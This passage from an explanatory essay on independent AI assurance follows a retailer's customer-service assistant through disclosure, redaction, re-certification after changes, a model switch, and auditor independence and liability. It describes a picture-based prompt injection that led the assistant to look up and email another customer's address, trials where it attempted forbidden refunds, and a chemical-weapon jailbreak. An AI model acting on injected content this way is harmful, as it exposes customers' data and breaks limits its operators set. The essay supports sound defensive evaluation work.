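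The hardest part of reporting a weakness can be finding someone to report it to. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36 per cent of 264 vendors had no channel for reports and only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. According to AI Frontiers, one researcher emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports about weapons through bounties, but participants sign agreements that forbid them to disclose even resolved weaknesses without permission. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks has no such agreement and lets researchers tell other affected companies.

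A reviewer should get a named security contact at the developer before testing starts, and refuse any confidentiality terms that would prevent a report to the insurer or another affected company. If the developer doesn't answer, the reviewer can report to CERT/CC, an American coordination centre that has passed reports between people who find security flaws and software makers since 1988. In July 2026, a group of universities released a tool that sends reports about AI to CERT/CC. The tool is new and depends on developers choosing to respond.

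### What the public version leaves out

Under the scope statement, the insurer does not see the exact wording of attacks, and a customer reading the retailer's website needs even less detail. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and letting companies publish a summary or redacted version.

| Left out of the public version | Reason |
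|---|---|
| The PDF, its variations and the wording of other successful attacks | Other companies' assistants may still be vulnerable |
| The filter's thresholds and the amount that triggers an alert | Fraudsters could stay just below them |
| Test messages reserved for later reviews | Engineers or developers could train on them |
| Personal data and employees' names | Publication would harm people without helping readers |
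| Details of a weakness that still has no fix | Publication would help attackers first |

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends maximum transparency as the default. This is a sensible starting point because companies can easily withhold embarrassing facts by calling them dangerous. Attack success rates, criteria, exclusions, the reviewer's fee and any "except for" in the conclusion give an attacker little help. The reviewer should approve the public text and list in it the kinds of material left out. Otherwise, the retailer could publish the opinion on configuration 1.1 and omit the sentence about the order lookup.

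### How long the conclusion holds

The insurer's cover runs for 12 months, and the assistant will change during that time. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", under which each certificate lists the conditions it depends on and someone flags or downgrades it after a material change. They would check slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review events such as new releases when they happen, and monitor settings continuously. They acknowledge that nobody yet agrees on how large a change should require a new review.

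The retailer and its insurer can settle this for one system by agreeing on a list.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The developer updates or replaces the model | The conclusion lapses at the switch unless the reviewer has tested the new model |
| The assistant gets a new tool, such as the power to change delivery addresses | The reviewer tests the tool, and its combinations with existing tools, before launch |
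| Someone changes the instructions, filter or refund limits | The retailer reruns the stored tests and sends the results to the reviewer |
| A fraud succeeds in a way the tests should have caught, or daily refunds reach twice their usual total | The reviewer suspends the conclusion until the cause is clear |
| Researchers publish a new class of attack | The reviewer tries it on the test copy within 30 days |
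| Twelve months pass | A full new review begins |

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated jailbreaking technique, an example of a new class of attack. A review that ended in January could not have covered it. New research on testing methods can also undermine an old result. In November 2026, the Institute published a case study of how the choice of attack policy can make evaluations of monitors misleading, which would be a reason to re-examine any conclusion that relies heavily on a monitor.

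The list works only if somebody notices when the events happen. Every night, software can compare the live instructions, filter settings and permissions with the recorded ones. It can also log which model answered each email. It can't detect changes inside the rented model, so the retailer also sends 100 stored attacks to a test copy every week. Suppose the model normally attempts a forbidden action in about two of the 100 attacks, and the alarm sounds if it does so in seven or more. If nothing has changed, the alarm will sound by chance about once in five years. If the rate has risen to 10 per cent, the alarm has an 88 per cent chance of sounding in the first week.

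Brundage and colleagues caution auditors against overreacting to changes. A new greeting in the assistant's instructions hardly justifies another visit from the reviewer, but it is still worth rerunning the stored tests. The model reads the greeting together with everything else, and rerunning the tests takes less effort than arguing about whether the change is material.

### One change of model

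In December the developer tells the retailer that it will withdraw the current model on 1 February. The replacement is more capable and can read pictures in attachments, which the old one could not. The retailer informs its reviewer and connects the new model to the test copy.

Some of the October evidence is still valid because the payment software hasn't changed. The reviewer sends it a few forbidden requests and confirms that it rejects them. Everything that depended on the model's behaviour needs testing again, so the testers rerun the stored tests and spend six tester-days on new attacks, mainly ones that use pictures.

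| Test | Old model | New model | New model with identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden refunds attempted in 200 stored trials | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Forbidden refunds paid in those trials | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest claims settled, of 1,000 | 965 | 972 | 970 |
| Stored attempts to obtain other people's data that succeeded, of 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Addresses sent out in 40 trials of a new picture attack | Not applicable | 3 | 0 |

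The new model looks at least as good as the old one on the stored tests. However, the new attack, which places small text in a photograph of a damaged parcel, made the assistant look up another customer's order and email out the address in 3 of 40 attempts. This violates the first criterion, that no stranger may obtain any customer's personal data.

The retailer had accepted the lookup's missing identity check because nobody had managed to exploit it. That depended on how the old model behaved, so the acceptance expires with that model. In January, the retailer ties the lookup to the customer's login. In the retest, the picture still triggers two lookup attempts by the model, but the software refuses both. On 29 January, the reviewer issues a new conclusion for configuration 2.0, with the same end date as the old one. The retailer's stored tests alone would not have caught the problem, and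 it would have leaked addresses from the first day after switching models.

### Who pays and chooses the reviewer

The retailer has assumed so far that its reviewer is honest, skilled and free to examine whatever it chooses. People in the field disagree about each of these assumptions.

Brundage and colleagues make the main case for private reviewers. They argue that developers can't credibly grade their own work, that many of the facts are confidential and need expert interpretation, and that a government may lack the staff or speed to do everything itself. Britain's Starmer government took a similar view in DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which described outside firms as especially important for independent verification and for companies without their own specialists. The roadmap counted over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, worth about £1.01 billion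 in 2024, and estimated that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down. Third-party firms made up a fairly small part of the market. The roadmap was also a plan for economic growth, and a larger market does not by itself mean stricter reviews.

A reviewer whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still be influenced by the hope of next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues write that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they want progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. Meanwhile, they want public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and lead auditors who own no shares in the company under audit. They also want audit firms to avoid depending heavily on one client. In other fields, the warning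 level is typically 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees coming from a single client, though they suspect AI may need a higher level because it has so few large developers. If the retailer pays £60,000 to a firm with annual fees of £400,000, it accounts for 15 per cent of them.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes this dependence at the largest developers. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates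 would change this. METR, another evaluator, takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. It has nevertheless disclosed that this free use and its need for access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies, so changing who pays for evaluations would not remove that pressure.

The consulting firm Accenture has a more conventional conflict of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture evaluators would work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Accenture has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other firms. NPR found no mention of the potential conflict in either company's press release.

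AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts, and Brundage and colleagues cite it with approval. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, considers it far too weak. He objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that developers can still use future access as leverage, and that donors to evaluators may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His main example, an evaluator whose sister offers him a job during the evaluation, is invented, so it shows what the rules would permit but not how often this happens. These gaps are easy to close in a single contract. The insurer can ask every tester about jobs and consulting in the past two years, current offers, and close relatives at the retailer or the developer.

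CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Even an independent auditor would achieve little under such a law. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, sees value in outside assessment "where appropriate" and leaves developers to decide when to engage assessors and how deeply. CDT would presumably see that discretion as part of the problem.

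In the retailer's case, the insurer could reasonably choose the reviewer from a list, and the retailer could pay a fixed fee before testing begins. The reviewer would send its conclusion directly to both. The insurer isn't neutral either, since a harsh report could justify a higher premium. This is another reason to print the retailer's objections in full.

### Competence, accreditation and liability

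Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the White House accord has a serious gap because it calls for independent assessment without defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with reviews of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent quality checks and, where appropriate, accreditation, in which an outside body checks that a firm is competent and impartial. She adds that the process must not become too expensive for smaller developers. Schellman sells accredited reviews and would probably gain from such rules, but her criticism of the accord is still correct.

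She also says a review needs two kinds of expertise, because the people who know how to attack a model are usually not the ones who know how to judge controls and evidence. Brundage and colleagues reach the same conclusion and suggest that firms work together under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole review. They propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities, overseen by a body like the one the United States created for company auditors after the Enron scandal.

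Little of this exists yet. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California's governor signed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and the other creating a register of evaluators. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who backed both, pointed out that evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they evaluate.

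An insurer can ask for the names of the people who will do the testing, since a firm may win the work with its best staff and then send beginners. It can also have an engineer plant two weaknesses in the test copy without telling the testers. If the testers find neither in three weeks, their failure to find others is very weak evidence that no others exist.

Liability gives reviewers another reason to be careful. The NTIA, an American government agency that advises on communications policy, suggests that independent evaluation may depend on both legal protection and exposure to liability, perhaps including the auditors' own. Suppose the reviewer's contract caps its liability at its £60,000 fee and a careless conclusion costs the insurer £500,000. The insurer would bear most of the loss, and the reviewer would have only a weak incentive to spend another week on testing. With no cap, few small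 firms could afford the risk, and those that could would fill their conclusions with exclusions. Testers also need protection when they attack a system in good faith, because a developer's terms of use often forbid the work they were hired to do. Brundage and colleagues would protect them only if they follow established good practice, so a careless tester who damages a stranger's system would still be held responsible.
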